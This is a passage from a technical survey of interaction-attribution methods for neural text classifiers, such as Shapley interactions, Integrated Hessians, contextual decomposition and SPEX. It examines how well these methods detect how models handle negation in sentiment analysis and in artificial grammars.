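The detection score squares each interaction, so positive and negative values can't cancel. For double negation, the interactions between a negator and "good" are −4 and +4, which give a detection score of 16 but an SII of zero. But the detection score has no sign, so it can't distinguish a negator from an intensifier.

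In the second stage, Archipelago merges strongly interacting pairs that share a token into larger groups, and scores each group $G$ by keeping only its tokens: $v(G)-v(\varnothing)$. This score can be positive or negative, but it again includes the tokens' separate effects, so "not bad" gets 1 instead of 3.5. Each token can also belong to only one group. In "not good or cheap", "not" applies to both adjectives, so all three words end up in one group and the result doesn't show which word governs which. Jumelet and Zuidema left Archipelago out of their test on English sentences for a similar reason, since several words in those sentences can depend on the same one.

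### Averaging over contexts

The SII and STII average a pair's interaction over all contexts, so computing them exactly for $n$ tokens requires $2^n$ model outputs. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore kept to sentences of at most 14 tokens, which need at most 16,384 outputs each. At a thousand outputs per second, a 14-token sentence takes about 16 seconds, while a 40-token sentence would take about 35 years.

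For longer sentences, researchers estimate the scores from a sample of contexts. One can put the tokens in random orders and record the pair's interaction each time, but every order then needs four runs for each pair. SHAP-IQ reuses each output for every score. If $w_S(T)$ is the weight of $v(T)$ in the formula for the group $S$, the estimate from $m$ sampled sets $T_1,\dots,T_m$ is

$$\hat\phi_S=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{w_S(T_r)}{P(T_r)}\,v(T_r),$$

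where $P(T)$ is the probability of drawing $T$. A single run thus counts towards all 190 pairs in a 20-token sentence.

The drawback is noise. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, prove that for SII scores of two or more tokens, the variance of this estimate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{m}\,\max_T v(T)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens in the group. When this bound is close to the actual variance, a text ten times as long needs ten times as many runs for pairs and a hundred times as many for triples. Since the bound also depends on the size of the outputs, subtracting a typical output from all of them first can reduce the noise. The interaction scores stay the same, because a constant has no interactions.

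Another estimator, KernelSHAP-IQ, fits all the scores together by regression. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but impractical for inputs with many tokens, because it has to fit so many scores.

### Derivatives instead of removal

If the effect of one input on a smooth function depends on another input, the second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ is not zero everywhere. The Hessian is the matrix of all these derivatives. Using it directly to score interactions can fail when the model is confident, because the output has flattened out and its derivatives are close to zero.

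Integrated Hessians adds up second derivatives along a straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the sentence $x$. It extends Integrated Gradients, which does the same with first derivatives to get an attribution:

$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

This attribution is itself a function of the input, so one can apply the method again to find how much $x_j$ contributes to the contribution of $x_i$. For two different inputs the result is

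$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

A token's embedding has many coordinates, so the score for two tokens is the sum of the scores for all pairs of coordinates, one from each token. Only the product $t=\alpha\beta$ matters, so the two integrals reduce to one with the weight $-t\ln t$, which in practice is approximated by a sum over points on the path. The weight is largest at $t\approx0.37$, where every token's embedding is 37 percent of the way from the baseline to its real value. No real text produces such embeddings, so this method also has the problem of testing the model on unfamiliar input.

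The scores are signed and add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ if they include a term $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each single token. These terms include part of the interaction between tokens. Suppose the output for "not bad" is $-0.5a-2b+3.5ab$, where $a$ and $b$ rise from 0 to 1 as the two words go from baseline to full strength. The pair's two scores, $\Gamma_{ab}$ and $\Gamma_{ba}$, add up to 1.75, which is half of the true interaction, and the other half goes to the single-token terms. For double negation, a similar calculation gives a total of $-4/2+8\cdot 2/9\approx-0.22$ for a negator and "good", so the positive and negative interactions nearly cancel here as well.

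There is a further problem with networks that use the ReLU function, which outputs 0 for a negative number and leaves a positive number unchanged. Its graph consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. In a network built only from ReLUs and linear layers, every interaction would appear to be zero. The usual remedy is to replace ReLU after training with a smooth curve,

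$$s_\kappa(z)=\frac1\kappa\ln\!\big(1+e^{\kappa z}\big).$$

A larger $\kappa$ keeps the network closer to the original but concentrates the curvature in a narrower region, so capturing it takes more points on the path. BERT and GPT-2 already use GELU, which is smooth, so they don't need this change.

Integrated Directional Gradients also extends Integrated Gradients, but to groups of tokens. It uses the first derivative in the direction of the whole group, so the integral is, up to a scaling factor, the sum of the tokens' separate attributions. The method takes the absolute value for each phrase in a parse of the sentence, and adds up the values of the phrases nested inside a larger phrase. The result ranks phrases by importance, but it has no sign and can't be used to distinguish a model that negates from one that adds.

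### Splitting the network's state

Contextual decomposition avoids replacements altogether. The network reads the real sentence, and the method keeps track of which part of its state comes from a chosen phrase. The original version applies to the LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and was common before transformers. An LSTM has a memory $c_t$ and an output state $h_t$, which it updates at each word:

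$$c_t=k_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate $k_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory to pass on. All three gates lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current word and on $h_{t-1}$.

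The method splits the state into $h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ involves anything outside the phrase. It splits the memory the same way, in three steps.

1. It divides each gate into shares. A gate applies a curved function to a sum of terms, some from the phrase, some from other words and one a constant. The share of a term is a kind of Shapley value, with the terms as the players.
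2. It multiplies out the products and sorts the resulting terms. A product of two phrase terms goes to $\beta$, as does a phrase term times a constant. Any product that involves another word goes to $\gamma$.
3. It repeats this for each word, then multiplies the final $\beta$ by the weights of the output layer to get the phrase's contribution to the logit.

Sorting the cross-terms makes interactions visible. Suppose that when the LSTM reaches "bad", the new content is −2 and the input gate is 0.3, of which 0.9 comes from constants and −0.6 from "not". If the phrase is "bad", only $0.9\times(-2)=-1.8$ goes to $\beta$. The remaining $-0.6\times(-2)=1.2$ also involves "not", so it goes to $\gamma$. If the phrase is "not bad", both terms go to $\beta$, for a total of −0.6. Ignoring any other effect of "not", the interaction is the phrase's score minus the scores of its two words, $-0.6+1.8-0=1.2$.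 In this example, "not" only weakens the negative score of "bad". A gate can't be negative, so an LSTM needs other parts of the network as well to reverse a word's score.

The split is imperfect because the standard version leaves the output gate whole, and this gate also depends on words outside the phrase. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that the versions extended to interactions can only score groups of adjacent words. In "not a particularly good film", these versions can score "not" with "a particularly good", but not with "good" alone. The sorting rules are also specific to one kind of network, although an adaptation to transformers has existed since 2024.

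The next table gives the costs for a 20-token sentence. For the gradient methods, it assumes 50 points on the path.

| Method | Signed? | What it can score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | yes | any group | 191 runs for all pairs |
| Archipelago | detection no, group score yes | groups that don't overlap | 422 runs to detect pairs |
| Exact SII or STII | yes | any group up to the chosen order | 1,048,576 runs |
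| Integrated Hessians | yes | pairs | 1,000 second-derivative passes |
| Integrated Directional Gradients | no | phrases in a parse | 50 gradient passes |
| Contextual decomposition | yes | adjacent words | 210 passes for all phrases |

### Long inputs and large models

Film reviews have hundreds of words, and prompts can have thousands. Methods for inputs of this length assume that nearly all interactions are negligible, then search for the few that matter. Some evidence supports this assumption. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions reproduced a model's output with little error on every masked version of an input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which most interactions must be negligible, including that the model doesn't rely on interactions among very many parts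 of the input. However, researchers can check every masked version only when the input is short, so the assumption is less certain for long inputs.

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, describes the outputs with a Fourier transform instead of dividends:

$$v(S)=\sum_T(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

Each coefficient $F(T)$ has a plus sign when an even number of the tokens in $T$ are present and a minus sign when an odd number are. For "not bad", the pair's coefficient is 0.875, and multiplying it by 4 gives the interaction of 3.5. In a longer text, multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives its Banzhaf interaction index, which is the equally weighted average of the pair's interaction over all contexts. For a group $T$ of any size, the index is $(-2)^{|T|}F(T)$.

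This change is meant to reduce the effect of noise. Computing a dividend for ten tokens means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) lists the Sparse Möbius Transform, which searches for dividends directly, as one of the practical methods for long inputs. The computation it needs grows only as $nK\log n$ when $K$ interactions matter, but according to Kang and colleagues, it fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

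SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps.

1. It runs the model on 256 versions of the text, with masks that follow a random but structured pattern. A Fourier transform of these outputs gives 256 sums, and each coefficient falls into exactly one of them. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one.
2. It chooses a set of tokens and switches them in every mask, so that those present become absent and the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group shares an odd number of tokens with the set, so each switch gives one bit of information about the group. The sets come from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications, which can identify the group even when noise corrupts some of the bits.
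3. It does the same with two other random patterns, and subtracts each coefficient it finds from the sums in all three. This can leave a single large coefficient in a sum that had two, and the search continues until nothing new appears.

With the paper's main settings, a text of 216 to 466 tokens takes 35,328 model runs, and one of nearly 2,000 tokens takes 43,008. For a sentence of up to 14 tokens, running every possible version takes less compute.

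Kang and colleagues measured each explanation's accuracy by $R^2$, the share of variation in the model's outputs that it predicts, on 10,000 random masks for each text. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for questions. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores only single words or sentences.

| Task | Length | SPEX | Single effects only |
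|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a passage | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The gap is widest for the short reviews. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it probably never received much of the text in the longest reviews. The questions are therefore the better test at that length.

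A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee a correct score for a particular "not". The $R^2$ test uses randomly masked reviews, and a random mask on a 300-word review nearly always keeps between 125 and 175 words. A single negation may account for very little of the variation in the model's output when about half the words are missing. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX found an average of 113.5 non-zero coefficients, fewer than the number of words.

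The running example in *SPEX* is a double negative, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, as the Shapley values did for two negators. SPEX instead identifies the interaction between the two words.

Kang and colleagues also compared their results with human labels. For questions about several articles, annotators had marked the sentences needed for the answer, and SPEX's strongest interactions matched these sentences better than other methods' did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this check because the labels list the sentences without showing how they combine, so they can confirm only that SPEX found the right ones.

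A follow-up method needs about a tenth of the runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, run the model on random masks and train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. They then calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keep the largest, of which about 200 are enough. (Their appendix gives the Banzhaf interaction index as $-2F(T)$ for groups of every size. For "not bad" this would be −1.75 instead of 3.5, so one should use the formula in *SPEX*.)

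The explanations were roughly 15 to 25 percent more accurate than ones without interactions on inputs that included reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words. Computing time fell less than the number of runs did, because fitting the trees also takes time. For DistilBERT, the speedup was about threefold.

ProxySPEX also assumes that important groups of tokens contain smaller important groups. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 examples from sentiment and image-captioning tasks. When they removed one token at a time from the groups with the largest coefficients, over 80 percent of the resulting groups also had some of the largest coefficients.

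Perfect double negation does not follow this pattern. With the outputs of 2 and −2 used earlier, only two Fourier coefficients are non-zero: 1 for the pair of negators and −1 for the negators together with "good". Removing one token from these groups leaves another important group only 17 percent of the time on average. SPEX should handle this well because it has just two coefficients to find. A decision tree has trouble because it usually splits on one token at a time, and no single token changes the average output. For example, when "good" is present, the outputs are 2, −2, −2 and 2, which average zero, and the average is also zero when "good" is absent.

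The trees do better when negation is weaker. If each negator halves the output as well as reversing its sign, the negator also has its own coefficient, a third the size of the largest ones, so a tree can make a useful first split on it. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do poorly when large groups matter but their subsets don't.

Thies and colleagues address another weakness, which is that ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees and not those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, writes the score as

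$$\phi_S(v)=\phi_S(\hat v)+\phi_S(v-\hat v),$$

where $\hat v$ is the trees' prediction. It computes the first term exactly, and faster than ProxySPEX does, then estimates the second from the sampled outputs. This correction can do more harm than good, because its noise grows with the length of the text and the size of the group. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 tokens, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

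Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, and it worked with more than 1,000 inputs. But Thies and colleagues calculated exact scores by brute force only for up to 25 inputs. With more inputs, they relied mostly on models whose structure makes exact scores easy to compute, such as decision trees. The accuracy of the scores for a language model on a long text therefore remains uncertain.

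Without the correction, two tokens that never occur on the same path through a tree get an interaction of zero. A zero for a single "not" in a long review may therefore mean only that the trees missed it. A researcher who knows which two words to test can skip the search and compute their interaction in the full text with four runs of the model.

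## Interaction scores for negation in sentiment classifiers

Researchers first applied interaction scores to negation in small sentiment classifiers, largely because a suitable dataset existed. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, built by Socher and colleagues, contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, each parsed into phrases. People rated each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence. "A bad film" and "isn't a bad film" therefore have separate labels, so researchers can check whether a model's scores change where the human ratings do.

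### An LSTM and its negated phrases

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, trained an LSTM to classify the treebank's sentences as positive or negative. It classified 87.2 percent correctly, compared with 83.2 percent for a classifier that ignores word order. They then searched the training sentences for phrases of fewer than ten words that the parse splits in two, with a negation word near the start of the first part and positive or negative sentiment in the second. Their list of negation words had 11 entries, including "not", "never", "lacks" and "remotely", which usually accompanies a negation rather than expressing one.

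Murdoch and colleagues scored the phrases by contextual decomposition, which measures how much of the LSTM's final state comes from a given phrase. For "isn't a bad film", the interaction is the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of the negation and of "a bad film". The interactions fell into two clearly separate groups, with phrases like "isn't a bad film", which people had rated positive, at one edge of the range for short phrases and phrases like "isn't very interesting" at the other. They concluded that the LSTM had learned a negation mechanism.

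The two groups are hard to explain if the network adds one fixed effect for "not" to everything else. But dampening, cancelling and reversing all produce this pattern of signs, and dampening is a real possibility in an LSTM because its gates can weaken a word's effect but can't make it negative. The slope test would help distinguish these three explanations, and it needs only the score of each negated part and its interaction with the negation, which Murdoch and colleagues already had.

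The network had also trained on the sentences that contained these phrases, so it could have learned some of them as whole phrases. Contextual decomposition produces a vector as well as a score for each interaction, and comparing the vectors gives a little evidence against this possibility. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails", which have different negators and negated words. The neighbours of "very funny" were other intensified phrases, such as "surprisingly sweet", so the vectors seem to represent more than whether a phrase is positive. Murdoch and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and a network that had learned each phrase separately might still give similar vectors to phrases used in similar reviews.

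They also computed interactions by leaving words out and recording the change in the output. These scores overlapped around zero, which they took as a sign that leaving words out misses many negations. That would follow if the LSTM handled all of these phrases correctly, but with an error rate of 12.8 percent, it probably doesn't. Where the network has no interaction, a score of zero is correct, so the method with neater results isn't necessarily more faithful to the network.

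### "Used to be my favorite"

Murdoch and colleagues introduce contextual decomposition with a phrase from a Yelp review, "used to be my favorite". It has no negation cue, but it is a complaint because the place is no longer the writer's favourite. Four word-level methods, including Integrated Gradients and leaving words out, rated "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The results for "not worth the time" were similar.

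To see whether this was typical, they collected phrases of up to five words that contained a part with the opposite sentiment. Word-level methods gave the positive and negative parts almost the same range of scores, while contextual decomposition separated them. Contextual decomposition also did best on longer passages in the film reviews, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.74, compared with at most 0.61 for the other methods. This statistic is 0 when two distributions don't differ in the expected direction and 1 when they don't overlap.

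The negative scores for "favorite", which Murdoch and colleagues treat as errors, may be correct, because a word's effect can be negative in such a phrase. In the earlier example of a model that negates well, "good" contributes +2 by itself, and the model outputs −0.5 for "not" and −1 for "not good". Removing "good" from "not good" therefore raises the output by 0.5, so the word contributes −0.5 there. Both contributions are correct, +2 for the word alone and −0.5 for the word under negation.

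For the same reason, the contextual decomposition scores for "used to be" and "my favorite" are not evidence of an operation. The first phrase's strongly negative score and the second's strongly positive score could add up to a negative total, and a model with no interactions would produce the same scores. The relevant measure for negation is the interaction score that Murdoch and colleagues computed for their negated phrases.

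### Addition with the right signs

Even opposite signs for "not bad" and "not good" don't always rule out addition. Many networks add up contributions and then pass the total through a curve that flattens at both ends. Suppose that "not" contributes $a$, the other word contributes $b$, and the output is $\tanh(a+b)$. With an output of zero when both words are missing, the interaction is

$$I=\tanh(a+b)-\tanh a-\tanh b=-\tanh(a)\tanh(b)\tanh(a+b).$$

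Suppose a sentiment classifier adds a score for each word and applies tanh to the sum, with scores of −1 for "not", −0.5 for "bad" and +0.5 for "good". The interaction, defined as the output for the pair minus the outputs for each word alone, is +0.32 for "not bad" and −0.16 for "not good". These are the signs one expects from negation, but "not" lowers the sum by the same amount whichever word follows it. The model therefore outputs −0.91 for "not bad", which is lower than its output of −0.46 for "bad" alone.

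In the earlier example with probabilities, where "good" outweighed "not", the signs of the interaction scores were enough to show that the model was additive. Here "not" outweighs "good", so one also has to look at the outputs. An LSTM applies a tanh to its memory before producing its final state, and contextual decomposition scores that final state. Some of the separation that Murdoch and colleagues found could therefore come from the curve of the tanh. It would be useful to check whether the score for the whole phrase "isn't a bad film" was above zero.

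### The same sentence in two models

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) report the outputs and interactions of two classifiers for the sentence "this movie was not bad". They computed the interactions with Integrated Hessians, the gradient method for pairs of tokens. One classifier was DistilBERT, which they fine-tuned on the treebank to 90.7 percent accuracy. The other was a convolutional network, which processes a few neighbouring words at a time. They trained it from scratch to 82 percent accuracy.

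DistilBERT classified the sentence as positive with 98.2 percent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 percent confidence. Its interactions were mostly negative, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". (A negative interaction between "movie" and a negative adjective isn't a fault in itself, since DistilBERT had these too.)

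DistilBERT's output and interaction score are more informative together than either is alone. Adding the effects of two negative words can't produce a confidently positive prediction, and neither can weakening the effect of "bad", unless the positive sentiment comes from "this movie was". So in this sentence, "not" and "bad" jointly had a positive effect. But a model that had memorised "not bad" would give the same output and a score with the same sign, so one would also need results for "not good" and for adjectives that rarely follow "not".

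The comparison also can't show why the two models differ. DistilBERT has a different architecture and was pretrained on a large amount of general text, and either difference could be responsible. A single error doesn't show that the convolutional network fails on negation in general, since even a good classifier makes mistakes.

Janizek and colleagues found two other patterns that make a positive interaction score harder to interpret. In "painfully funny", the word "painfully" has a negative attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny". "Not" has the same two signs in "not bad", although "painfully" is an intensifier, and only the sentiment of the other word distinguishes the two cases. The researchers also found that multiple negative adjectives describing the same noun interact positively with each other, even without negation. They call this saturation, meaning that once a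 review contains one harsh word, a second makes less difference. The tanh example works the same way, so a "not" that the model treats as just another harsh word would also interact positively with "bad".

### When "not" is only a negative word

Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, offer a reason why simple networks would treat "not" in this way. They studied how a word's score changes during training, using a theory that becomes exact as the network's layers grow infinitely wide. For several simple models, the score $s_e$ of a word $e$ changes approximately as

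$$\frac{ds_e}{dt}\approx\frac{\rho}{m}\sum_{(x,y)}y\,g(-y\,s_x)\,\omega(e,x).$$

The sum runs over the $m$ training examples. The label $y$ of an example $x$ is +1 or −1, $s_x$ is the model's current score for it, and $\rho$ is a positive constant. The factor $g$ is close to 1 when the model gets the example badly wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right. $\omega(e,x)$ is roughly how often the word occurs in the example. The word's score goes up with each positive example that contains it and down with each negative one.

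"Not" occurred 2,086 times in the negative examples and 813 times in the positive ones, so training lowers its score. The theory also predicts that a convolutional network will score a group of neighbouring words at roughly the sum of the individual words' scores, if the weights of its last layer start out large enough. A simple self-attention model, which uses a transformer's attention mechanism, should do much the same with a weighted sum.

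To test this, Sun and colleagues trained small models on the treebank's sentences and its labelled phrases. They then put "not" in front of adjectives such as "inventive" and "sloppy". In the self-attention model, "not" correctly lowered the scores of positive adjectives but also lowered the scores of negative ones. A convolutional network and a single-layer transformer showed similar patterns. When Sun and colleagues removed the negator from 65 phrases that began with "not", "never" or "hardly", the self-attention model's score rose every time.

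This is the clearest evidence of addition in any of these experiments, and it comes from outputs rather than interaction scores. It rules out reversal for the negative adjectives, but there could still be some dampening. Suppose that "not" multiplies a word's score by 0.8 and then subtracts 1, and that "not" alone scores −1. "Good" then falls from 2 to 0.6 and "bad" from −2 to −2.6, which matches the drop for both words in the experiment. The interaction is −0.4 for "good" and +0.4 for "bad". A researcher who looked only at these signs would conclude that the model handles negation, even though it scores "not bad" lower than "bad".

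One model did raise the scores of negative adjectives after "not". It multiplies each word's vector by a matrix derived from the previous word, similar to the design of Hermann and colleagues. Sun and colleagues see multiplication as a better way to combine meanings, but their own theory suggests that the model may have memorised word pairs. For this model, $\omega$ counts how often the exact pair of words occurs in the training example, so examples that contain "not dull" do not help it learn "not sloppy". An infinitely wide version of the model would memorise the sentiment of each pair separately. The trained model's vectors had only 64 numbers, so it may have generalised more than the theory predicts. Testing it on pairs absent from the training data would show whether it did.

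All these models had similar accuracy on the test sentences. The multiplying model got 81.3 percent right, the self-attention model 80.3 percent and the convolutional network 79.2 percent. A model can therefore fail on negated negative adjectives and lose little accuracy, so training provides only a weak signal to correct the failure.

The results are consistent with the convolutional network's mistake on "this movie was not bad" and may well explain it. They can't extend to all transformers, because DistilBERT classified that sentence correctly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis becomes difficult for networks with many layers.

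### The same pair in many sentences

Following a pair of words through many sentences is one way to address the weakness of single examples. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this in *Can I trust you more?* with a method called Mahé, which runs a classifier on thousands of altered versions of a sentence and trains a small neural network to predict the outputs. The small network's weights indicate which words interact, and Mahé then fits a score to each interaction.

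They applied it to an LSTM they had trained on the treebank, using test sentences and longer film reviews. The table lists some of the pairs they found, with the share of sentences in which each interaction had its usual sign.

| Pair | Usual sign | Sentences | Share with that sign | Average words between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | negative | 213 | 96.7% | 1.4 |
| not, funny | negative | 155 | 97.4% | 0.65 |
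| not, miss | positive | 133 | 97.7% | 0.66 |
| never, off | positive | 36 | 100% | 1.4 |
| falls, flat | negative | 169 | 97.6% | 0.17 |
| bad, worst | positive | 44 | 95.5% | 5.5 |

The signs for "not" are correct for negation, and the gap between the words shows that the LSTM had not simply stored "not good" as two adjacent words. But the table includes only sentences in which Mahé detected an interaction, so it doesn't show how often the LSTM failed to connect the two words.

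The other pairs show that a consistent sign proves little. "Falls flat" is an idiom, and "bad" and "worst" are two harsh words whose effects tend to saturate, yet both pairs are about as consistent as "not" and "good". Even for "not" and "miss", the model could have memorized a recommendation such as "not to be missed". Tsang and colleagues also found positive interactions for "too" with "bad" and "only" with "worse", which they regard as errors by the LSTM. Saturation is a simpler explanation, since the total can still be very negative when the interaction is positive.

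Tsang and colleagues reversed the sign of the interaction between a pair of words, such as "not" and "good", in their fitted model for a single sentence, then trained the LSTM on the changed outputs. The sign nearly always reversed in other sentences with the same pair, while accuracy on the test set fell by only 1.5 percent on average. The LSTM therefore seems to handle "not" and "good" in a shared way across sentences rather than separately in each one.

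Tsang and colleagues report the effect only on the pair they changed, so their result doesn't show whether the LSTM has a general operation for "not" or has learned each pair separately. Testing another pair could have helped distinguish these explanations. Changing how the LSTM treats "not good" should also change how it treats "not funny" if the operation is general, but should leave "not funny" much the same if it learned the pairs separately.

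One of their examples, "the film is really not so much bad as bland", shows another limit of pairwise interactions. "Not" and "bad" interact, but the sentence is hardly praise, because it replaces one complaint with another. A model with only single-word effects explained 62 percent of the variation in the LSTM's outputs around this sentence. Adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" raised that to 75 percent, and adding another among "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 92 percent. The LSTM's response to "not" in this sentence also depends on "bland", which a score for "not" and "bad" alone can't represent.

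The abstract of *Can I trust you more?* gives double negation as its first example of an interaction, but none of the pairs the paper reports consists of two negators. The closest is "not" with "miss", a verb with a partly negative meaning. These results therefore can't show whether the LSTM could apply "not" to a phrase that was already negated.

### Asking about missing words

In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) let users ask about combinations of present and missing words. Each query is a logical formula in which $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ marks a missing word, which is unrelated to the word "not" in the sentence. Together, $\wedge$ and $\neg$ can express any logical formula. The answer to $\text{not}\wedge\neg\text{bad}$ is the sum of the terms for all sets of tokens that include "not" but lack "bad". In the simplest version, these terms are Harsanyi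 dividends.

For "That was not bad", a standard word-level method gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". The queries gave a high score to the two words together and low scores to each without the other. This is better evidence of a joint effect than two high attributions, which could come from separate effects. But the low score for "bad" without "not" is strange, because "bad" alone is a complaint and so has a dividend of −2 in the running example. One would expect small separate effects and a large joint effect from an idiom, not from an operator acting on a word that already has a meaning.

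A second example, "not very good", raises the same problem. Suppose a model scores "good" at 2, "very good" at 3, and "not", "very" and "not very" at 0. Suppose also that adding "not" to "good" or "very good" reverses the sign of the score and halves it. The dividends are then 2 for "good", 1 for "very" with "good", −3 for "not" with "good", and −1.5 for all three words. Schnake and colleagues found large terms for "not" with "good" and for all three words, as expected. The other terms were weaker, including the one for "good" alone, which should have been the second largest in magnitude.

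The method may explain this. Schnake and colleagues can compute the terms by masking words, but for "not very good" they used propagation, which traces the output back through the network along paths from token to token. All these paths come from one run on the full sentence. The term for "good" therefore measures what reached the output through "good" alone when "not" was also in the input, and it needn't resemble the network's output when given only "good". This could also explain the low score for "bad", if it too came from propagation. Recomputing both examples by masking would help show whether the scores reflect the model or the method.

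The three-word term shows whether "not" applies to "very good" as a unit. In this example, the interaction between "very" and "good" is +1 without "not" and −0.5 with it, because "very" then makes the phrase more negative. A model that had only learned to reverse "good" after "not" could leave the effect of "very" unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' interaction trees include a similar measure, which compares the interactions inside a phrase with and without a neighbouring phrase.

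Queries can also separate the two interactions in double negation, −4 and +4, which the Shapley interaction index averaged to zero. With unweighted dividends and negators $n_1$ and $n_2$, the query $n_1\wedge\text{good}$ adds the pair's dividend of −4 to the three-word dividend of 8. The result is +4, the interaction when the second negator is present. The query $n_1\wedge\text{good}\wedge\neg n_2$ leaves out the 8 and gives −4, the interaction when the second negator is absent. Schnake and colleagues compute terms only for sets of up to four tokens in their automatic search for informative queries. This is enough for two negators and an adjective, but not for everything that "not" can govern in a longer sentence.

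## Whether interaction scores recover known grammar

Nobody knows in advance how a sentiment classifier combines "not" and "bad", so nobody can check whether the interaction score for the two words is right. Jumelet and Zuidema avoided this problem by training networks on artificial languages whose rules they had written. They checked whether each scoring method gave its highest scores to the symbols that the grammar links, then tried the same methods on English, where the right answer is much less certain.

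### Networks trained on a known rule

For each language, Jumelet and Zuidema generated well-formed strings from the grammar and made ill-formed ones by changing a single symbol. They then trained a small LSTM, with one layer and 20 hidden units, until it classified every training and test string correctly. Small transformers gave similar results. They argue that a network can get every string right only by relying on the rules of the grammar. That holds for the simplest of their three languages, but the other two allow a shortcut. In the bracket language described below, changing one bracket always leaves some type with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could catch every ill-formed string by counting.

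Jumelet and Zuidema call such a network a grey box. We have good reason to think we know which rule it follows, but we don't know how its weights carry it out. In a glass box, a researcher sets the weights by hand and so knows the whole computation. *XAI-Units* (2025) takes a similar approach to single-token attributions, using models whose mechanisms are known, including some with interactions.

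Perfect accuracy shows how the network classifies strings like those in the data, but most interaction methods also need its outputs on strings with missing tokens, which this accuracy doesn't measure.

To compare methods, Jumelet and Zuidema used the Average Relative Rank, or ARR. For each symbol $i$, one ranks its possible partners by their interaction scores with $i$ and finds where the true partner $j$ comes. The relative rank $r_{ij}$ is 0 if the true partner has the lowest score and 1 if it has the highest. The ARR is the average over the set $\mathcal{I}$ of true pairs,

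$$\text{ARR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{I}}r_{ij}.$$

Random scores give about 0.5. Here is an invented example for the string "([])", with the true partners in bold.

| | ( | [ | ] | ) | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 1 |
| [ | 0.5 | – | **0.4** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ] | 0.2 | **0.4** | – | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ) | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | 1 |

Each outer bracket scores highest with the other, but each inner bracket scores higher with one of the outer brackets than with its own partner. The ARR is $(1+0.5+0.5+1)/4=0.75$. The ARR depends only on the order of scores within each row, so a method can get a perfect ARR even if the sizes of its scores are badly wrong. This makes it a much weaker test than the slope test for negation, which depends on the sizes.

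### Two identical symbols

The simplest language has three symbols and only requires the first two symbols of a string to be the same. Everything after them is random, so the only true interaction is between the first two. The table gives the ARR for three kinds of replacement: zero vectors, symbols from well-formed strings, and symbols from corrupted strings.

| Replacement | Group ablation | Archipelago | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
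|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

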